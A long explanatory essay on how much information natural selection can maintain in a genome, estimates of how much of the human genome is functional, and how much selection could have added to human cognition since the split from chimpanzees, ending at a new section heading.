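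By Haldane's formula, an organism with none of these mutations would need to leave ten trillion times as many offspring as the average. But nearly every organism in this population would have between 1,300 and 1,500 mutations, and the chance of one having none is about e^(−1,400), so in practice such an organism would never be born. The limit of 1/μ and the argument against selection on thousands of useful variants at once both rest on the fertility this organism would need.

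This derivation assumes random mating, harmful effects that add up, and a cull that always removes the least fit. Selection can protect more information if similar organisms mate with each other, because this puts more of the harmful mutations into the same children. When the commenter who had switched off sex paired similar organisms, the population kept about 25 sites at a mutation rate of 0.1, compared with 20 under random mating.

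Perfect culling is unrealistic, because animals die of accidents and bad weather regardless of their genes. But a human-sized genome leaves a lot of room for imperfect selection. If culling is only a tenth as effective, so that survivors have 0.08√M fewer mutations than average, M rises a hundredfold to 140,000, which is still only about one site in 20,000. However, each mutation then lowers its carrier's chances of survival by only about 0.02 per cent. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, random drift is nearly as strong as selection that weak, so some harmful mutations will spread to everyone by chance.

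The most doubtful assumption, as in MacKay's model, is that genes have additive effects. When genes interact, shuffling can split up combinations that worked. But interactions can also help. If each extra mutation does more damage to organisms that already have many, deaths from selection are concentrated among organisms with the worst genomes, as in the model's cull.

### Messages in fruit flies

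The 1/μ² rule counts good sites, but many sites are bad at the extreme size, so the rule doesn't measure information. Watkins found a way to measure it using a story about two geneticists, Alice and Bob. Alice is in prison and wants to send Bob a message. She can't edit DNA, but she can catch wild fruit flies and breed them in her cell for many generations, choosing which ones reproduce. On an agreed day she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The most information Alice can send this way is the most that selection can put into a single fly's genome.

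Bob is allowed to catch only one fly. If he could catch thousands, Alice could encode her message in the proportions of different genes across the population, and no single fly would contain it. But a fly builds its body from its own genome, so it couldn't use information spread across the population in that way.

In Watkins's model each site has two settings. Alice picks an ideal genome and, in every generation, breeds from the half of the flies that match it best. Each site in a child comes from a randomly chosen member of the breeding population, so the child can have hundreds of parents. This is unrealistic but makes the mathematics simple.

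If the genome is short, selection can keep every site right, and the message is as long as the genome. This works up to Eigen's limit of ln 2/μ sites. When the genome is very long, each site matches Alice's ideal only slightly more often than chance. Let p be the proportion of sites that match. In each generation mutation reduces p by 2μ(p − ½), and selection raises it by about 0.8 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the matching proportion is about 1/(2√L), so in balance

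p − ½ ≈ 0.8 / (4μ√L)

A site that matches with probability p holds about 2.9(p − ½)² bits when p is close to one half. With p at 51 per cent that is only 0.0003 bits, but a billion such sites hold almost 300,000 bits. Multiplying by L gives the total:

information ≈ 0.115/μ²

Once the genome is long enough, the limit no longer depends on its length, L, so making it longer spreads the same information more thinly. For a mutation rate of one in 1,000, a short genome can hold at most about 690 bits and a very long one at most about 115,000.

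Asexual flies would do much worse, because only new mutations would give Alice variation to choose from. Even if she bred only from the best fly in each generation, the message could hold only on the order of (log N)/μ bits, where N is the population size. Going from 1,000 flies to a million would only double that limit. Watkins confirmed the difference by simulating populations of 500 with genomes of up to a million sites, where each child inherited from two parents instead of the whole population.

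The result for sexual species requires a population of more than about 1/(4μ). At a mammalian mutation rate, that is 25 million breeding animals, whereas humans have an effective population size of about 10,000. In a population that small, drift removes most of the variation that selection could use. Putting 10,000 into Watkins's equations reduces the limit from about 10¹⁵ bits to about 5 × 10¹¹ bits, which is still about 75 times the human genome's maximum capacity.

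Hledík and colleagues credit Peck and Waxman with a related result in *Is life impossible?*, a 2010 paper about the origin of complex organisms. Its calculations also showed that a species can maintain more information than the older limits allow, and that recombination helps it do so.

### What it costs to keep a bit

Alice's method kills half the flies each generation, which is a cost of selection of one bit. Hledík and colleagues asked how much information selection can maintain per unit of cost. They started with one site that has a better and a worse variant.

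If the worse variant is lethal, selection keeps the site right almost all the time, so it holds one bit. In a population of N organisms with one copy of the genome each, Nμ bad copies arise per generation, and removing one costs about 1/(N ln 2). The average cost is therefore μ/ln 2, and dividing one bit by that gives

information per unit of cost ≈ ln 2/μ

This is Eigen's limit again. For a mammal species with a maintenance cost of one unit, it is 69 million bits, or nearly 9 megabytes.

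Removing a milder mutation has a lower cost of selection. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent lasts about 100 generations on average, so under Haldane's rule it still causes one death. But the cost of selection depends on how much relative fitness varies, and for small differences it rises with their square. By the same definition of cost, removing this mutation has only about a two-hundredth of the cost of removing a lethal one. In a population of constant size, most offspring have to die or fail to breed anyway, and mild selection only slightly changes which ones do.

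The cheapest case is selection so weak that drift largely decides which variant the population has. For a site whose better variant has a small advantage s, Hledík and colleagues found

information ≈ N²s²/(2 ln 2)

cost ≈ Nμs²/(2 ln 2)

Both are tiny, but their ratio is N/μ. The cost is small because every organism has the same variant nearly all the time, which leaves selection no differences to act on. Occasionally the population switches from one variant to the other, and a slight bias in these switches is enough to keep the better variant more common in the long run.

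The N/μ formula is accurate when Nμ is much less than 1, as it is in humans. The fuller formula is N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)]. In very large populations it becomes 1/(4μ²), which is consistent with Watkins. With N = 10,000 and μ = 10⁻⁸, it gives a trillion bits per unit of cost.

Hledík and colleagues used their simulation of 40 organisms with 1,000 sites to check that many weakly selected sites could share a genome without interfering with one another. The population maintained its 88 bits at an average cost of selection of 0.0012 bits per generation, the same as removing the least fit organism in every 1,200. This is 71,000 bits per unit of cost, just under the 74,000 that the formula predicts. If the mutations had been lethal, the same cost would have maintained fewer than 2 bits.

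For most species N/μ is far larger than the genome, so Hledík and colleagues suggest that genome size or some other factor is the tighter limit. Each weakly selected site holds little information, so storing much of it takes many sites. At 0.088 bits per site, as in the simulation, all three billion positions in the human genome would hold about 33 megabytes.

### From the model to real genomes

The trillion-bit figure assumes that every site is inherited independently. In real animals, neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, and a good variant can be lost because it sits beside a bad one. Hledík and colleagues simulated 10,000 sites with and without recombination. Without recombination, the population held less information at every strength of selection. In that case, Watkins's limit for asexual species, roughly (log N)/μ bits, applies however strong selection is. Real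 chromosomes fall between these two extremes, and nobody has worked out exactly where for a genome as large as ours.

Strong selection lowers the figure even when recombination is free. Once the cost in these simulations rose to about 0.1, sites began to interfere with one another. In a small population, a good variant may by chance occur mostly in organisms that are unfit for other reasons, and strong selection eliminates it along with them. The most severe selection maintained less information than moderate selection did because it eliminated so much useful variation that little was left to recombine.

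Some of the genome must be under strong selection, since a cell can't work with a badly damaged gene for copying DNA. Watkins accepts that Eigen's limit applies to the parts that have to be exact, but suggests that the instructions for when to switch genes on and how a body develops might be more tolerant, so that thousands of sites could each have a small effect. Genomes could then use much more of the capacity that sex provides. But Watkins doesn't know whether such spread-out instructions tend to evolve, or whether they would last if they did. The advantage of sex in these calculations depends on this, since a species that needed every functional letter to be exactly right would gain much less from sex.

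There is also no general theorem for maintaining information, as there is for adding it. The figure of N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)] is for selection that always favours the same variant at each site, and Hledík and colleagues say it is unclear whether any other kind could do better. *Fisher Information Limits on Genetic Stability, Diversity, and Regulation* (Glasenapp and Gatenby, 2026) proposes, partly by analogy with quantum physics, a point beyond which selection can't keep a single two-variant site stable, but it gives no bound for a whole genome. Hledík and colleagues think more work is needed before anyone can use these formulas to estimate how much information a real genome contains.

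## How much information does the human genome hold?

The theoretical limits on maintaining information hardly restrict a genome of human size, so biologists have to measure how much of its 750-megabyte capacity selection uses. They mostly do this by comparing species. Selection removes harmful mutations, so DNA that matters changes more slowly over millions of years than DNA that doesn't. Biologists call the slow-changing DNA constrained.

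### Comparing mammals

*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) uses insertions and deletions, which are mutations that add or remove letters, to estimate how much DNA selection protects. The team lined up the genomes of pairs of mammals and measured the distance from each insertion or deletion to the next. In DNA that does nothing, these mutations fall more or less at random, so it is easy to predict how many long stretches should have none. Real genomes have many more of these stretches than predicted, and the estimate comes from the excess.

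Rands and colleagues' estimate depended on which species they compared. Humans share about 111 million constrained bases with horses but only 69 million with mice, whose DNA has diverged further from ours. They concluded that DNA gains and loses functions as species evolve. They estimated that half of constrained noncoding DNA (DNA that doesn't spell out proteins) has gained or lost its function in about the last 130 million years. The same turnover in protein-coding DNA would take over a billion years.

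They then extrapolated to zero divergence between species, which gave 8.2 per cent of the human genome, or 253 million bases. At two bits per base, that is 63 megabytes, with a 95 per cent range of 55 to 72. The extrapolation assumes steady turnover, and Rands and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may be somewhat too high.

A larger comparison gave a higher figure. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, used the genomes of 240 species from the Zoonomia project. They scored each position by how little it had varied, and compared the scores with those of ancient repetitive DNA that probably has no function. At least 332 million bases had varied too little for chance to explain, which is 10.7 per cent of the genome, or 83 megabytes. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*,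 gives the same number of bases as 11.6 per cent, dividing by a slightly smaller total for the genome.

The 332 million is a statistical total, and Christmas and colleagues could identify only 101 million of these bases individually. That comes to 25 megabytes, which matches the figure Yudkowsky withdrew only by coincidence. Christmas and colleagues set their threshold so that about 5 per cent of the identified bases would be false positives. The number of identified bases more than doubles if the threshold allows 20 per cent to be false positives.

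Comparisons between distant species can miss DNA that became important only recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports that DNA constrained only in primates also shows signs of selection in living people. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on differences between living people in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*. Harmful variants seldom become common, so selection is probably acting on a region where nearly all the variants are rare. They estimated that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9 per cent of the noncoding genome. At two bits per base, that is roughly 50 to 70 megabytes, close to the estimates from comparing species.

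In *Information Theory of Genomes*, Parkhomchuk used a different method and estimated only 20 megabytes. The method measures how varied the pairs of neighbouring bases are in each 5,000-base stretch, then converts that variety into information using a curve fitted to the density of protein-coding DNA. The estimate is weaker evidence because the method assumes that the information in coding and noncoding DNA rises and falls together. The method also implies that a mosquito's genome holds over three times as much information as a fruit fly's.

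### The dispute over the upper limit

In 2012 the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), an international project to identify every functional element in the human genome, assigned biochemical functions to 80 per cent of it. At two bits per base, that would be 600 megabytes. According to *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders*, the project drew on studies of 147 types of cell, and most of the genome took part in at least one biochemical event in at least one type. For example, a cell might copy a stretch of DNA into RNA, or a protein might attach to it.

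These events can happen without helping the organism. Proteins that switch genes on and off bind to short sequences of letters, which turn up by chance all over a long genome. The Zoonomia researchers examined 15.6 million places where these proteins bind, and Ponting notes that 88 per cent of them showed no conservation across mammals. A later ENCODE paper, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, defines a functional element more narrowly, requiring a molecular product or an activity with a role in regulating genes or the genome.

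The biologist Dan Graur tried to rule out the 80 per cent figure using genetic load. Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, starts from a formula for average fitness, measured against a person with no harmful mutations:

average fitness = (1 − 2μ_d)ⁿ

Here n is the number of functional sites, counting both copies of the genome, and μ_d is the rate of harmful mutation at each. To keep the population from shrinking, the average person must have 1 ÷ (average fitness) children. If 80 per cent of the genome were functional, each couple would need 102 children at Graur's lowest mutation rate, and more children than there are stars in the visible universe at the highest. Even at the lowest rate, 100 of the 102 children would die or fail to breed.

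For most of human history, couples needed at most about 3.5 children to keep the population steady. Graur took four as the most a population could tolerate and concluded that no more than 15 per cent of the genome can be functional, or about 112 megabytes. (The PubMed abstract of *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* gives 25 per cent.)

This result depends on a very low rate of harmful mutation. Graur's lowest rate assumes that only 4 per cent of mutations in functional DNA do harm, while the paper's best estimate from experiments is about 40 per cent. If the true share is above 20 per cent, the same calculation limits functional DNA to less than 2 per cent of the genome. Graur calls that limit clearly false and concludes that harmful mutations must be a small share. But the calculation could equally be wrong. Similar reasoning in *The Case for Junk DNA* gives a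 limit of 1 per cent if people can cope with one harmful mutation per generation, and 10 per cent if they can cope with up to ten. Humans and mice have both kept 2.2 per cent, so the 1 per cent limit is too low.

In *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) point out that Graur mistakenly compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations. The old limit of 1/μ looked so strict because it relied on the same imaginary organism. Even if only 5 per cent of the genome is functional, the chance of having no harmful mutations is about e⁻³²⁰.

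They ask instead how fit the fittest person in a population of a billion would be. Let n now be the number of functional sites in one copy of the genome, u the rate of harmful mutation at each, and s the loss of fitness from having two bad copies of a site, with one bad copy costing half as much. The average person then has about 4nu/s single bad copies. This number varies between people with a standard deviation equal to its square root, and each bad copy costs s/2, so fitness (strictly, its logarithm) has a standard deviation of

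(s/2) × √(4nu/s) = √(nus)

The fittest of a billion people is about five standard deviations above the average, so that person's fitness is e^(5√(nus)) times the average. If the whole genome were functional and s were 0.001, this would be 1.9 times the average. If s were 0.01, it would be 7.4 times, which might be hard to achieve. Graur's standard would give 79 trillion times the average in both cases.

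Galeota-Sprung and colleagues think many criticisms of ENCODE are well founded, and they don't claim that most of the genome is functional. They point out that a half to two-thirds of the human genome consists of inactivated transposable elements, stretches of DNA that once copied themselves from place to place. A lungfish genome is also 60 times as large as ours, and it is hard to see why a lungfish would need so much more information. The case against 80 per cent therefore rests on this kind of evidence and on the comparisons between species, with very little support from genetic load.

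### Why counting sites can give too many bits

All the conversions to megabytes above give each functional site the maximum of two bits. Adami and colleagues use a formula that allows for less:

information at a site = 2 − H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the four letters, and p is each letter's frequency at that site in a well-adapted population. If only one letter works, H is zero and the site holds two bits. If two letters work equally well, the site holds one bit, and if three do, it holds about 0.4 bits.

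Protein-coding DNA has much of this slack. Cells read it three letters at a time, and the 64 possible triplets have only 21 meanings: 20 amino acids and a stop signal. A commenter under *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* pointed out that a triplet can therefore hold at most 4.4 bits of information about a protein, although its three letters could hold six.

In some functional DNA, the letters may not matter. Graur (2016), in *The evolution of imperfection and imperfection of evolution*, distinguishes "literal" DNA, in which selection acts on the order of the letters, from "indifferent" DNA, which only needs to be present. An example would be a spacer that keeps two other sequences the right distance apart, where a deletion would do harm but a change of letter would not. The 63-megabyte figure could be too high, because Rands and colleagues detected constraint from insertions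 and deletions, so their 253 million bases could include spacers that hold almost no information.

Interactions between genes can make the overcount much worse. Peck and Waxman start with a naive estimate of 49 megabytes for the human genome, enough for the text of about 80 books, then show why such a count is unreliable. In their example, a genome with five million sites gets stuck after about 17 helpful mutations. The example comes from the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. N is the number of sites, and K is how many other sites affect each site's contribution to fitness.

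When K is zero, each site has one best letter regardless of the others. A random genome has the wrong letter at about three-quarters of its sites, and selection eventually corrects them all, so two bits per site is the right count. When K is as large as possible, changing one letter gives the genome a new fitness unrelated to the old one. A mutation spreads only if the new fitness is higher, and each mutation that spreads reduces the share of sequences that are fitter still, typically by a factor of about 2.7. A genome of five million sites has 15 million neighbours that differ by one letter, so evolution stops when only about one sequence in 15 million is fitter. That takes about ln(15 million) ≈ 17 steps. Every site then counts as functional, although nearly all the letters are still random.

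Real genomes can't be close to this extreme, since real populations keep responding to selection for many generations. But nobody knows how large a correction is needed for the interactions in a real genome.

### Aaronson's objection

Scott Aaronson had made a similar point in 2007, in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He imagined a programmer writing software in which many bits appear at random, many others follow mechanically from earlier bits, and the programmer can choose only a limited number. In one sense, the finished program holds no more meaningful information than the chosen bits. But someone who examined it might find that every bit did something, because the chosen bits work together with the random ones. It might not even be possible to rebuild the program from a description as short as the chosen bits, because the program also depends on the random bits.

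Yudkowsky accepted that selection can produce more functional DNA than the number of bits it adds. The reply was that a genome has no mechanism for computing what its next letter should be, so selection has to protect every functional letter from copying errors, whatever its origin.

Functional letters need protection, but Yudkowsky's limit of 100 million of them did not hold in the simulations of sexual reproduction. Without that limit, a fairly small amount of selected information could support many more functional sites, as Aaronson suggested. The number of functional sites matters for copying a particular genome letter by letter, but producing any equally good design requires only the selected information, because other random letters would have worked just as well.

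### Why counting sites can give too few bits

A count of functional sites leaves out information that selection has spread thinly across many sites. Hledík and colleagues suggest that selection may act on a few high-level traits, each of which depends on sites scattered across the genome. Selection on any one site would then be too weak to leave a clear mark, even if selection controls the trait precisely.

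There is some evidence for this in the noncoding genome. Di and colleagues ranked possible functional sites by how well they were conserved in other species. The top 5 per cent of noncoding sites accounted for fewer than 20 per cent of harmful noncoding mutations. Even near the middle of the ranking, about 20 per cent of mutations were harmful. A list of the most conserved positions, such as the 101 million from Zoonomia, will therefore miss much of the DNA under selection.

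Di and colleagues' own total leaves out mutations that change fitness by less than one part in 100,000. A rough calculation suggests how much information this could omit. Hledík and colleagues' formula for one weakly selected site implies that an advantage of one in 100,000 maintains about 0.03 bits in a population with an effective size of 10,000 and two copies of the genome per person. If all three billion positions were like this, they would hold about 11 megabytes. The figure rises with the square of the population size, so it would be higher if our ancestors' populations were larger most of the time.

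The estimates of 60 to 80 megabytes are probably too high. They count two bits for every constrained base, even where several letters would work. They also leave out weakly selected sites, but the overcounting could easily outweigh that omission.

### The brain's share

Biologists have no good measurement of how much of this information concerns the brain. Worden's estimate of at most 1.25 megabytes for any animal's brain depends on a speed limit that fails in finite populations. The constrained DNA is also hard to sort by organ. Christmas and colleagues found that half of their 101 million constrained bases had no annotation in ENCODE's catalogue, so the function of those bases is unknown. Ponting adds that laboratory tests have probably missed many of the switches that work only in rare cell types or early in development, which could include much of what builds a brain.

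Counting the genes that are active in the brain would greatly overestimate how much of the genome is specific to it. Most human genes are active somewhere in the brain, and many do jobs that every cell needs, such as releasing energy from sugar or repairing DNA. The genes that mammals have conserved most strongly are of this general kind. Christmas and colleagues found that they tend to be involved in processing RNA and laying out the embryo. If a gene helps to build both the brain and the kidney, the only brain-specific part may be a short switch that turns the gene on in the right cells at the right time.

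Counting active genes can also miss DNA that the brain depends on. In the inherited disease phenylketonuria, a faulty gene keeps the liver from properly breaking down one of the amino acids in food. Without a special diet, affected children develop severe intellectual disability, even though the gene is active mainly in the liver. We also can't measure the information about cognition by counting the genes whose failure harms it. This gene is essential for normal intelligence, but it encodes a liver enzyme and holds no information about how to reason.

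Even brain-specific DNA includes instructions for breathing, hunger, balance and sleep. The genome is also far too small to list the brain's connections one by one, so much of what it holds about cognition must be general rules for growing and adjusting them. The same rules may also build parts of the brain that have little to do with reasoning. If so, there would be no separate stretch of DNA for general intelligence that we could measure.

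## How much could have been added since the split from chimpanzees?

Nobody can identify the DNA for human reasoning and count its bits, but we can use the date of our split from chimpanzees to put an upper limit on the amount. Chimpanzees don't learn calculus or land aircraft. If whatever lets humans do these things entered the human line after the split, selection had a limited number of generations to supply it.

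*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Rounding up to 6.5 million years gives 260,000 generations of 25 years each. At one bit per generation, the strict limit from the older calculations, selection could have added 260,000 bits, or about 33 kilobytes, roughly the size of a long magazine article in plain text. At the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues calculated for a human-like population, the total is 156 million bits, or about 20 megabytes.

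Under the general bound, the total depends on the effective population size N and on C, the cost of selection that goes into new information:

total ≤ 2 × N × C × 260,000 bits

Doubling either N or C doubles the answer, and nobody knows either number well for our ancestors.

| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total since the split | A tenth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura's estimate from genetic load | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes | 0.9 kilobytes |
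| One bit per generation | 1 | 33 kilobytes | 3 kilobytes |
| N = 10,000, C = 0.003 | 60 | 2 megabytes | 0.2 megabytes |
| N = 10,000, C = 0.03 | 600 | 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| N = 100,000, C = 0.03 | 6,000 | 195 megabytes | 20 megabytes |

The population size in the last row is conceivable. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos had an effective population of 198,000, so the human line may have stayed well above 10,000 for some time after the split. But 195 megabytes is more than twice what the whole genome seems to hold, so the bound hardly limits anything for a population that large.

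Only part of each total could have gone to cognition, because selection was also changing how our ancestors walked, gripped, ate, kept cool and resisted disease. The last column follows Worden, who assigned a tenth of the total to the nervous system as an illustration. The true share could be several times larger or smaller.

### Counting the changes

The genomes themselves give a check on these totals. Without selection, new mutations take over a population at the same rate as they arise in a single copy of the genome. One particular change of letter at one particular position therefore had a chance of about

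260,000 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 3 ≈ 1 in 1,150

of taking over in the human line by luck. (The 3 is there because each letter can mutate into three others.) If selection made that change certain, it added log₂ 1,150 bits, or about ten. A position can't store more than two bits in the long run, when chance would make all four letters equally likely. Over a period as short as this one, chance would nearly always leave the old letter in place, so a specific change is much more improbable than one in four.

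At ten bits per change, selection could have fully determined about 26,000 changes under the strict budget and about 15 million under the 20-megabyte budget. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions* (Luo, Mangan and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of mutations separating humans from chimpanzees in the tens of millions. Roughly half of these should have occurred on the human side. Selection would have had to determine most or all of those human-side mutations to use up the 20 megabytes.

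Luo and colleagues think that only a small fraction of the 15 million contribute much to human traits, but there is no agreed count. If the fraction were 1 per cent, selection would have supplied at most about 1.5 million bits, or 190 kilobytes. This is six times the strict budget and about a hundredth of the permissive one.

The actual figure for the same number of changes would be lower, because weak selection adds less than ten bits per change and because some useful variants were already common before the split. If half the ancestral population carried a variant, making it universal adds only one bit. Such variants may have been plentiful, because in a population with an effective size of 198,000, two copies of a stretch of DNA typically trace back to a shared ancestor about 400,000 generations earlier, which is longer than the time since the split.

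Single-letter changes are also only part of the difference. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome has no simple one-to-one match in the genome of another ape. Gaps in the alignment cover 5 to 15 times as many letters as single-letter differences do. Many of these gaps are in repetitive DNA near the middles and ends of chromosomes, but some are in duplicated regions rich in genes. Each ape species has gained or lost slightly more than 1,000 genes compared with humans. These differences need not contain much information, because one accident can copy or delete tens of thousands of letters at once, and selection then only has to favour or reject the result.

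### Fast-changing DNA

Biologists looking for the changes that mattered often start with human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other mammals for tens of millions of years and then changed quickly in humans. Tan, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, count about 3,000 of them, with an average length of 260 letters. About 96 per cent lie outside protein-coding DNA, and many are enhancers, which raise the activity of a gene.

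Tan and colleagues studied one called HAR123, which is 442 letters long and differs between humans and chimpanzees at nine of them. When they deleted it from human stem cells, the cells had trouble turning into the progenitor cells that produce neurons. Putting the chimpanzee version in its place largely restored the process, but more cells lagged at early stages than with the human version. Mice without HAR123 showed less cognitive flexibility, which is evidence that the switch matters to mammalian brains in general. Only the replacement experiment tests the effect of the nine changes, which was subtle.

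If all 3,000 regions had nine changes, and selection had fully determined every one, they would account for about 34 kilobytes. That would use up the strict budget, but most of the regions are shorter than HAR123 and probably have fewer changes. They don't all affect the brain, either. Tan and colleagues mention one that affects limb development and another that may have helped give humans more sweat glands than chimpanzees.

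Luo and colleagues looked instead for the regions that changed fastest in the human line, whether or not they were conserved in other mammals. They compared 20 complete genomes from humans and other apes, looking for regions with at least 29 mutations within 500 letters. They found 1,596 in humans, 2,517 in chimpanzees and 2,403 in bonobos, so rapid change in parts of the genome is not unique to humans. The human regions show signs of ancient selection, but they also have unusually high mutation rates. *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development* points to another cause, biased gene conversion, in which DNA repair favours some letters over others and can spread them through a population even if they don't help the organism. Counting fast changes as adaptations would therefore overstate the effect of selection.

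### Small changes that enlarge the cortex

A few genes found only in humans affect how many cells the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, produces before birth. The best studied is ARHGAP11B. According to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, it arose about five million years ago, when a mutation copied the first eight of an older gene's twelve coding segments. The copy had no effect on cortical growth at first. Later, one DNA letter in it changed from C to G, which made cells cut 55 letters out of the gene's RNA message and gave the protein a different ending.

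Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, tested the altered gene in organoids, pieces of brain-like tissue a few millimetres across. They put the gene into nine chimpanzee organoids and a control into nine others, and marked the treated cells with a fluorescent protein. Two days later, the share of marked cells that had become basal progenitors, a type that helps the cortex expand, was twice as high with the gene as without it. In human organoids, blocking the action of the gene's protein reduced dividing basal progenitors to the chimpanzee level.

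An organoid can't show whether more progenitors lead to better reasoning. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the gene gave marmoset fetuses a larger and more folded cortex, and gave mice a larger cortex and better cognitive performance. By the calculation above, selection had to supply only about ten bits to make the change from C to G certain.

Another case is NOTCH2NL, a gene family that began when a segment about 70,000 letters long was copied. At two bits per letter, that segment would take up more than half of the strict budget, but selection didn't have to assemble it letter by letter. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025), in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, tested one member of the family, NOTCH2NLB, in mouse embryos and chimpanzee organoids. It enlarged the pool of early progenitors but did not make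 them produce more basal progenitors, so the researchers doubt that it could have expanded the cortex on its own. A neighbouring human-specific gene, NBPF14, made more cells leave the early pool and become basal progenitors. With both genes, the tissue produced more basal progenitors without depleting the early pool.

New genes like these are rare. *Developmental gene expression patterns driving species-specific cortical features* suggests that much of the difference between species comes from when each uses the genes they share. This fits a 2006 finding, reported in *Complexity constrains evolution of human brain genes*, that proteins active in the brain have changed unusually slowly in humans relative to the rest of the genome.

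The cell types are mostly shared too. *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type* (Starr and Fraser, 2025) reviews surveys that found very few types of cortical neuron specific to primates and none specific to humans. Its own analysis of over a million neurons from six species found that common types generally changed more slowly than rare ones, presumably because a harmful change in a common type does more damage. The main exception was in humans, where the most common type, which connects different areas of the cortex, had changed much faster than expected.

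To find out whether selection was involved, Starr and Fraser used data from organoids grown from fused human and chimpanzee cells. Each cell contains both genomes in the same environment, so if the human copy of a gene is less active than the chimpanzee copy, the cause must be in nearby DNA. Without selection for higher or lower activity, genes should become more active about as often as they become less active. Of 32 autism-linked genes whose activity had changed in the human line, 27 had become less active. Starr and Fraser think selection favoured lower activity, though they can't entirely rule out a past relaxation of selection. Either way, the changes were to the activity of existing genes in an existing kind of cell.

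### Worden's inference

Worden reached a similar view of the human brain from the speed limit alone. Animals have had brains for over 500 million years, while the rapid enlargement of the human brain took about two million, less than 1 per cent of that time. Selection could supply only a few bits per generation, and only some of those could have gone to the brain. Worden therefore concludes that we share about 99 per cent of our brain design with other primates. On this view, the human brain would have more circuits but few new kinds of circuit. Worden also concludes that language must be built mainly on older cognitive abilities.

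The calculation supports this under the strictest limit, a tenth of a bit per generation. Selection could then have added at most 26,000 bits since the split, which is 0.26 per cent of the ten million that Worden allows for any animal's brain. Both numbers are upper limits, so the true share could be higher. If the older design held only one million bits, the new part could be 2.6 per cent, which is still small.

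The argument fails under the permissive estimate of 600 bits per generation. If a tenth of the 20 megabytes added since the split concerns the brain, that is 2 megabytes, more than Worden allows for the entire brain. Selection could not have kept adding 600 bits per generation throughout the history of brains, because 100 million generations at that rate would produce ten times as much information as the genome can store. Some other limit must have applied to the older design. If the whole genome holds 60 to 80 megabytes and a tenth of it concerns the brain, 2 new megabytes would be between a quarter and a third of the brain's inborn design.

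Worden's conclusion still looks roughly right, because the genomes show little sign that selection added anywhere near 20 megabytes. If it added the illustrative 190 kilobytes and a tenth of that went to the brain, the brain would have gained 19 kilobytes, or about 0.3 per cent of a 6-megabyte design. The shared genes and cell types support the conclusion better than the speed limit does.

Worden also applies the limit to a 2014 proposal by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues that merge, the mental operation that lets us build sentences inside sentences, appeared in a single rapid event less than 200,000 years ago. He supposes that merge needed 24 bits of new design. In a breeding population of about 10,000, the chance that someone would get all 24 bits right by accident is about 1 in 2,000, so Worden rejects the proposal.

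The calculation behind this argument covers only one generation. There are about 8,000 generations in 200,000 years, so the right combination should arise about four times. Worden also argues that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little for so important an ability, but the change that made ARHGAP11B work took about ten bits. A limit on bits therefore doesn't rule out the proposal, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

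### What the budget leaves out

A small number of bits can have a very large effect. Adding two zeros to change "repeat 10 times" to "repeat 1,000 times" may let a program do something it couldn't do before. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes a possible biological example. Mice with the human version of an enhancer called HARE5 had faster-dividing progenitors and a larger cortex than mice with the chimpanzee version, although the experiment did not control for where in the mouse genome the DNA had landed. The possibility of large effects from few bits makes the claim that human intelligence needed little new information more plausible. It also means we can't tell from a small information budget whether the resulting change in ability was small.

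Another objection is that chimpanzees may have lost abilities that humans kept. A few mutations can disable an ability, and selection need not add anything. If the common ancestor was cleverer than a modern chimpanzee, comparing the two living species would exaggerate what the human line gained.

Other apes help to test this. Gorillas can't do calculus either, and Yoo and colleagues estimate that their line split from ours 10.6 to 10.9 million years ago. If the missing functions evolved after that and only the ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos lost them, the strict budget rises from 33 to about 55 kilobytes. If the functions are older, gorillas must have lost them as well. Starr and Fraser used gorillas to study genes linked to autism, and found that the genes' activity in gorillas was closer to the chimpanzee level, so most of the change had happened in humans. Similar comparisons could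 reveal losses in chimpanzees, but only for traits that biologists can measure in all three species, and nobody has a list of the functions that general intelligence needs.

The common ancestor may also have had most of the complex parts already, and chimpanzees may have lost none of them. Commenting on the 2006 study in Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace*, the biologist Stephen Dorus noted that primates' mental advances took place over the last 25 million years, so important changes in brain genes could have come well before the split. Twenty-five million years is at least a million generations, enough for 125 kilobytes at one bit per generation or 75 megabytes at 600 bits. Memory, vision and learning from experience are older still, and human reasoning uses all of them. The budget since the split limits what selection added to these abilities, but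 the full specification of general intelligence also includes whatever it needs from them.

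## Would natural selection build a general ability at all?

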